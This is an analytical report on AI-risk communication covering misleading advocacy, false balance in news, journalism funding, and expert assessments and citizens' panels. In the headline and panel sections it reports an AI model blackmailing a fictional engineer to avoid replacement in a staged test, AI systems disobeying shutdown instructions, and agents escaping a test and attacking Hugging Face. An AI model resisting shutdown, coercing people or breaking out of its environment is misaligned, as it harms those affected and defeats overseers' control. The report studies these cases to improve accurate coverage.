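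"Misleading" is a fairer word than "lying", but the right standard is still what the listener will predictably believe. By that standard, a researcher who wants development to stop can support a company's safety policy as better than nothing. If he calls it a sensible middle way, people will infer that he thinks it is enough, and he has misled them. The message test was run by campaigners who wanted to use anger about jobs to win rules against catastrophe. They published this aim, which counts in their favour, though few people who sign a petition about jobs will read it. The standard also applies to an investor who opposes a safety law because of its cost but talks only about China.

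### Keeping AI out of party politics

Some effective altruists advise advocates to keep AI safety out of existing party conflicts. They cite ozone protection, which governments mostly treated as a technical problem with a clear moral purpose. They recommend joint statements by people from both parties, early briefings for journalists of different political leanings, and a confidential database where companies report incidents, so that the parties argue from the same facts. This advice fits Jacobson and colleagues' finding that how a problem was defined could trigger a partisan split in state legislatures.

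Under the same advice, safety advocates should stay neutral towards AI ethics because Republicans associate work on bias with the left. This part is harder to defend, because anyone who follows it will keep quiet when an AI ethics researcher is right, which is when Bristow and colleagues want people to speak.

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio objects that keeping politics out of the debate is itself a political choice. He has attended policy meetings where everyone could support "safety" and "responsibility" but questions about corporate power seemed divisive. He says people at such meetings discuss laws to stop a superintelligence from controlling society but avoid asking whether AI companies might do so. He adds that nobody wants to hear about the Chevrolet Corvair, a 1960s American car whose dangerous design led to important changes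 in how cars were made.

Susan Wright made the same complaint about Asilomar, and it is a good one, because leaving power off the agenda benefits whoever already has it. But some questions about AI are technical. Whether a model broke out of its test environment has the same answer for Republicans and Democrats, and it helps both if someone establishes that answer before they argue about who should pay, who may stop a company, and who decides. Advocates go wrong when they present those later questions as technical.

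Salvaggio mainly argues that debates on AI safety need sceptics. He noticed that people at AI safety meetings apologised before they expressed a doubt, as if to prove they still belonged. He also thinks constant talk of near-superhuman machines is itself dangerous, because it encourages people to trust fragile systems with decisions the systems will get wrong.

Some of his other claims have held up poorly. In October 2025 he called the evidence that AI was on its way to general intelligence flimsy, and attributed many apparent improvements to design tricks that made chatbots seem more reliable. Less than a year later, an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. He also believes that people who fear extinction have been much more persuasive to lawmakers and journalists than sceptics have. That is hard to reconcile with the senators in Leach's study or with the small share of news articles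 that mentioned extinction.

None of this weakens his case for inviting sceptics. A system can solve a famous problem and still be a bad judge of a benefit claim, and the forecasters who doubted that AI would quickly transform the economy have so far been right. A group that makes its doubters apologise is also likely to leave its mistakes uncorrected. But sceptics should meet the standard they set for everyone else and say in advance what an AI would have to do to change their minds.

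### False balance

Journalists have long followed a rule of reporting both sides of a dispute. Robert Entman described balance as giving legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides roughly equal attention. The rule works well for a dispute about taxes. It also saves time, because a reporter who can't check a scientific claim can quote someone who denies it. But it produces false balance when two positions get equal standing despite unequal evidence.

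In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) gave the best-known demonstration that balanced coverage can mislead. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Scientists largely agreed that people were contributing to the warming, but just over half of the 340 sampled articles that dealt with this question gave roughly equal attention to the view that natural fluctuations could explain it.

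*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise for 17 newspapers or pairs of sister papers in five English-speaking countries. Its sample contained 2,662 relevant articles from 2005 to 2019.

| How articles explained global warming | Boykoff and Boykoff, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly or only by human activity | 41.2% | 90.1% |
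| Roughly equal attention to human and natural causes | 52.7% | 5.6% |
| Mainly with doubt about human causes | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The later sample includes letters and opinion pieces and covers more countries, so the two columns are not strictly comparable, but the difference between them is far too large for sampling to explain all of it. Balance on the causes of climate change had become rare, though a few conservative papers were less accurate than the rest. Yet researchers had cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as proof of a continuing problem.

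Boykoff and Boykoff also looked for balance in reports on what to do about warming. According to ScienceBlog, they found it in 78% of articles and considered that a bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts their finding about the science but objects that they confused the science with the separate question of what to do. Scientists can say how much the planet will warm, but whether to cut emissions by law or by voluntary agreement also depends on what people value, so a reporter has good reason to quote both sides.

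The usual remedy for false balance is to give each view space in proportion to the evidence for it or the number of experts who hold it. Climate reporters could do this because about 97% of the relevant scientists agreed that people were contributing to global warming. There is no such figure for extinction by AI because the experts disagree so widely. A reporter who treats the danger as either established or a fringe belief is claiming an agreement that doesn't exist.

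An article that quotes one expert from each extreme, such as Yampolskiy and LeCun, would mislead readers by suggesting that experts are either certain of doom or certain of safety. In the same space, it could report the range that covers the middle half of expert estimates, with the best reason for a high figure and the best reason for a low one.

Dividing the story into separate claims also helps, as Schneider and Inkstain suggest. What a model did in a test is usually a matter of record, and a reporter should state it without finding someone to deny it. Experts dispute how likely such behaviour is to lead to disaster, so the story should report the spread of their views. Ordinary balance is appropriate for claims about what governments should do, and the story should include more than two sides where they exist.

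### What the news says about AI, and who is quoted

British newspapers once treated AI mainly as business news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of articles focused on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

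More recent studies find the press warier of AI. University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found an American, a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper were more critical of AI from 2020 to 2023 than researchers had assumed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies wrote cautiously and paid more attention to current uses than to speculation. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The choice of sources may not cause the tone, since reporters may rely on the company alone when they write about a launch that was good news anyway. Still, calling someone who has tried the product and doesn't sell it is a precaution that takes little effort.

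Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether the caution in American and Canadian coverage is specific to AI. They collected 8,924 articles on AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024, from English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and 4,000 articles on other subjects from the same outlets. Two language models summarised the moral of each story and classified its tone as negative, neutral or positive.

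North American articles on AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to teach caution than those from elsewhere. They were also more often negative: 33.1% were, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8%. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone, the gap in caution shrank to 5 points.

The comparison with other subjects is the more convincing part of this result. Adjusting for tone may remove too much, because an article that warns about AI will naturally sound negative. The other regions aren't a neutral standard either, since Chinese news organisations, for example, work under government control. Even so, an American who reads repeated alarming stories about AI should take into account how the same papers cover other subjects.

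### Who pays for AI journalism

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about its reporting. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then added a note about the connection. Tarbell replied that it never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it.

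NBC should have told readers about the connection from the start, but the connection did not make the story false. Tani says that Tarbell's fellows have at times written favourably about AI and have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a viewpoint. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* makes a harsher case, but the subjects it lists include cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use, so the fellows were not writing only about extinction.

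OpenAI pays for journalism too. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to fund four local newsrooms for Axios. It already had arrangements with 19 publishers and news organisations. In 2023 it also gave the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, $5 million and the same amount in credits for its technology. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a further $5 million and $3 million in credits. Axios nevertheless published the November 2026 report that many OpenAI employees thought their strongest models unsafe to release, and a story that embarrasses the funder is better evidence of independence than any promise to keep funders out of editorial decisions.

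News outlets' owners can have interests as well. The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reports that The Washington Post ran editorials and guest columns in favour of data centres, often without clearly stating that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which operates many of them. A fair rule would require the same disclosure whether the money comes from a philanthropist worried about AI, an AI company or the outlet's owner. Readers still wouldn't learn which stories went unreported for lack of money.

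### Rewriting a headline

An editor has to find out whether an event took place before improving the headline about it. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he was getting in its way. News sites around the world repeated the story. The colonel then said that he had misspoken, and that nobody had run such a simulation and he had been describing a thought experiment. Rewording could not have fixed those headlines. Bristow and colleagues list a made-up story of this kind among the grievances against people who warn about AI.

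A harder case is a headline such as "AI blackmails engineer to avoid being shut down". In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

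The headline suggests a real victim and a single event in ordinary use. The Center for AI Safety advises advocates to avoid hyperbole and cite real incidents, but it makes a similar mistake by giving "AIs blackmailing humans" as an example. The blackmail occurred in a real test with a fictional human. Writing "Chatbot plays blackmailer in researchers' role-play" would be just as misleading, because nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone.

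A better headline is "Told it would be replaced, AI tried blackmail in most runs of a staged test". It is longer, but it keeps the surprising part and makes clear that it happened in a staged test. The first paragraph should add that the engineer was fictional and that the researchers had left the model few other options. Expert disagreement about whether a model would do this in a real office belongs further down, since none of the experts disputes what it did in the test.

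## Expert assessments and citizens' panels

Advice to advocates and journalists works only if they follow it. Governments and universities have also set up institutions whose procedures are meant to keep debate open regardless of who takes part. In an expert assessment, a large group of specialists reviews the published research on a subject and explains what it shows and what it leaves unresolved. In a citizens' panel, ordinary people chosen by lot study an issue, question experts and give a judgement. The results of both depend heavily on who decides what the members discuss.

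### How the International AI Safety Report is made

After the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a regular review of research on advanced AI. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The government also commissioned the second edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat.

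More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sent comments, as did the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI's effects on society. The writers then decided which comments to adopt.

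The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who fear catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks AI is a normal technology. His co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, so readers can't tell which passages Narayanan or Hinton would have written differently.

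The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out rules for the first edition. Bengio had to seek agreement among the Expert Advisory Panel, but he had the final say on scope, choice of writers and wording. A panel member who still disagreed with the near-final version could have the objection printed in a footnote or appendix. The rules gave this right only to the nominees of governments and the United Nations, not to writers, companies or civil society groups.

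Most of the disputes in the 2026 edition are between outside researchers. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how much AI will affect jobs. Some expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Early evidence showed no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. From this, readers can learn what the dispute is about and which facts bear on it. The executive summary is less helpful on the pace of progress up to 2030, because it describes a slowdown, continued progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible without indicating how likely each is.

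Bengio and colleagues also say that researchers have documented many cases of AI-generated fraud and sexual imagery but still have limited systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are.

### Line-by-line approval

Scientists write long technical chapters for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with a short summary for policymakers. Governments then approve the summary line by line. They decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence, but the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters.

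This procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, because its own delegates accepted every line. It can also remove what politicians most need to know. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject because cutting it was all they could agree on. The chapter itself was unchanged, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

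Governments do not approve the International AI Safety Report in this way, so they cannot delete any of its sentences but also do not have to stand by them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for a United Nations panel on AI, in which an advisory council could change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed, and dissenters could attach notes. No single member could block a finding, but two-thirds of the council could still rewrite one that the scientists thought correct.

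Scientists can also understate their disagreements without government involvement. In 2007 the climate panel projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel did not think the research allowed an estimate. The report said this, but people repeated the numbers more often than the caveat. Michael Oppenheimer and three other researchers argued that year that the emphasis on consensus had played down the more extreme possibilities. Emphasising consensus would do more damage in an assessment of AI, because experts disagree about most of what matters for the risk of extinction.

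### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members serve as individuals, and two are American. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

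The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. One section lists questions on which the members could not yet draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI helps amateurs make biological weapons and whether existing rules on AI work. The report does not cover military uses of AI, because governments excluded them when they set up the panel.

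Within a week, critics were asking how the panel had reached its conclusions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The preliminary report claims only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It does not explain how members settle disputes or choose priorities. It names the donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* adds that four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

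Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture, and they are right, because it does not show that anyone's interests changed a finding. They want members to declare their interests, and the panel to define consensus and set out competing views with the grounds for each. Their criticism of the procedure is more convincing than their complaint that the report puts catastrophic risk first and covers existing harms in too little depth. The report's executive summary discusses sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots before catastrophe, and later chapters cover human rights, children and the environment. But the panel gives no reasons for this balance, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is right.

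The two assessments also overlap. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, at least two of the UN panel's members were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and the UN panel cites that edition. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

They do differ in how they describe the "evidence dilemma" that both say policymakers face. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the danger of waiting, so someone who reads only that summary may conclude that acting early carries no risk.

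### Keeping up with the technology

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report was out of date before it appeared. The writers finished it in early December 2024, but later that month OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. His team then published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, they explained that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The climate panel, by comparison, takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports.

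The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the same problem within weeks. Its July report used a laboratory example of AI systems disobeying safety instructions to avoid being shut down. That month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. On 21 September the panel released a brief on the attack, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which was quick for an international body. The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

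The panel's briefs are quicker to produce than its annual reports but receive less scientific scrutiny, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The press release was more dramatic than this careful separation would suggest, declaring that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". On the same day, some of the panel's own members warned against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that investing in fear was not helpful. Her employer has a commercial reason to prefer calm, but Ressa, who does not work for an AI company, made a similar point. Bengio said that experts still disagreed about what they could plausibly extrapolate from the evidence. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to include that disagreement in its reports.

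### How a citizens' panel works

Organisers of a citizens' panel often invite thousands of people at random. They then draw lots among those who accept, so that the final group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, education and region. The second draw cannot fully correct for who accepts, because people who already find AI interesting or who have free weekends are more likely to say yes.

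Members receive briefing material that should present the main positions fairly. They discuss it in small groups, usually with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. In a citizens' jury or assembly, they then agree on recommendations.

A deliberative poll ends with a survey instead. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Participants rate proposals from 0 to 10 before they see the briefing and again at the end. Because they don't have to agree on a text, they feel less pressure to go along with the group.

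Many deliberative polls also survey a control group that does not take part in the discussions. Suppose support for a law rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the control group. Probably something outside the event, such as a news story, explains 5 points of the participants' rise, and the event explains the other 7. The 2023 collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters had no control group.

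### What happened when panels discussed AI

In Ireland, an organisation of patients, scientists and companies convened a jury of 24 people from September to December 2024 to consider AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury called AI a defining opportunity for the country but wanted strong laws to make sure hospitals and clinics used it ethically.

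The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers a broader exercise in French-speaking Switzerland. In November 2025, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, which the organisers published alongside a survey of 734 residents. The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that the public used AI heavily despite serious concerns about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. A survey of 734 people can estimate public opinion to within about 4 percentage points. An assembly of 40 could be off by 15 points even if its members were chosen at random, so it is useful for its reasons and proposals rather than its vote count.

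Deliberative polls provide better evidence of changes in opinion. One covered the use of AI in deciding where to settle refugees, whom to place in a welfare-to-work programme, and whom to release on parole. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that participants became more supportive of using AI in such decisions after learning about these cases. The poll had a control group, so the learning and discussion probably caused the change. In the second Meta Community Forum, which Facebook's owner held with Stanford researchers, people in several countries discussed AI in 166 small groups. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that the attitudes of AI users and non-users moved closer together.

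The strongest evidence that deliberation can narrow differences between supporters of political parties, rather than between users and non-users, comes from other subjects. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for a national minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 83% to 59%. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* concludes that moderated discussion in a mixed group seems to reduce polarisation even on bitterly disputed issues, but notes that the evidence comes from people who met face to face.

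The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American poll held in October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on software that helps make decisions about jobs, health care and housing. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. These numbers are large enough to detect a big change in overall opinion, but not a small change in the gap between parties. If the national group included 80 Democrats and 80 Republicans, the measured gap between them would have a margin of error of about 15 points, roughly the size of the partisan gaps on extinction and on a pause in the autumn 2026 polls. Surveying the same people twice helps somewhat, but a poll this small could still miss a real narrowing of such gaps.

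A group's opinion can also shift for bad reasons, such as members following the crowd in an information cascade. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined what people said during deliberation and how their groups' opinions changed afterwards. Groups tended to move towards positions that members had supported aloud, which could be conformity. But the link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, while the novelty of an argument made no such difference. This suggests that good reasons had some influence, but the evidence is correlational, and speakers may have given their best reasons for views the group was already coming to hold.

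### Who sets the question

All these procedures give a lot of power to the people who write the brief. Participants in the October 2025 poll discussed decision-making software but not generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They could say how a landlord should use an algorithm, but they were given no proposal to stop companies from building superintelligence. The Irish jury's subject was how to use AI in health care, which assumes that hospitals will use it.

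The choice of examples matters just as much. The participants who discussed refugees, welfare and parole might have become less supportive of AI if they had studied the Idaho Medicaid algorithm that led to a lawsuit. Their poll shows only the effect of learning about three particular uses. Concluding from it that people come to like AI as they learn more about it would repeat the mistake in the familiarity hypothesis about nanotechnology.

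Companies have begun to sponsor or join these events. Stanford CDDRL announced that Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash had joined a forum on AI agents. A company can learn from such a forum how people want its products to behave, but it has little reason to ask them whether it should sell those products.

Pollsters can also choose questions that produce agreement. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (2026) reported widespread agreement between Republicans and Democrats on more than a dozen issues, including the risks of AI. The Program had picked the questions because both parties had supported the same policies in its earlier surveys. The agreement may well be real, but the results don't show how many other questions would have divided people.

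Expert assessments have the same weakness. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues say that they consulted widely first, and that the UN panel would look at the broader concerns. The British government defended its summit's agenda in the same way, but the defence is stronger here because the UN panel published on bias, privacy and the environment five months later. Still, a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will get a partial list of AI's dangers.

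The best-known safeguard is to let outsiders check the brief. The Belgian federal government had an oversight committee for its 2024 citizens' panel on AI. Such a committee is most useful if its members disagree and can reject material before the participants see it. Participants can also help correct a slanted brief if they are allowed to choose their own questions for the experts or ask for other witnesses. Outside reviewers of the International AI Safety Report can challenge a sentence, but they are less likely to get a missing chapter added because they see the full draft long after Bengio has settled the scope. A footnote does list the subjects dropped from the 2026 edition.

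Evidence that the safeguards work is mostly indirect. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs met only with people who shared their politics, and both sets of groups became more extreme. The contrast with the 2019 event in Texas suggests that mixed groups, moderators and balanced briefings help, but it doesn't show which matters most.

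Organisers often cite participants' approval, as Alice Siu of Stanford did when she mentioned the high ratings people gave the Meta forum. Those ratings show that participants found the event worthwhile, but they are poor evidence that the briefings were balanced, because people rarely notice when an argument is missing. A better test would put the same question to two randomly selected panels, with opposing camps each briefing one of them. If the panels still reached similar conclusions, who writes the briefing would matter less than critics fear.

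### What governments and the public did with the results

Governments have at least included the expert assessments in their international discussions. The 2026 edition came out in time for a summit in India that month, and the UN panel's preliminary report fed into talks between governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's next annual report is due for a second round in New York in May 2027. But neither team recommends policies, so it is hard to trace any law to their work. Before the Indian summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect it to produce treaties, but he thought such meetings helped countries coordinate informally. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, voted against the UN panel.

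Citizens' panels on AI have had less visible influence. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee asked for a citizens' assembly on AI as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). According to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee repeated the request in June 2026, which suggests the first request was not enough. Irish politicians have followed an assembly's advice before. In 2018 the country voted to end its constitutional ban on abortion after a citizens' assembly recommended a change. Parliament had set up that assembly and agreed to consider its conclusions, whereas a patients' organisation convened the jury on AI in health care.

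Reaching the wider public takes a separate effort. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters have studied proposed laws before a referendum and written a short statement of the main facts and arguments. The state printed these statements in the pamphlet it sends to voters, and researchers found that people who read them knew more about the proposed laws. The Swiss assembly's 20 proposals appeared in a university report, with no comparable distribution to the public, and few people who had not taken part are likely to have read it.
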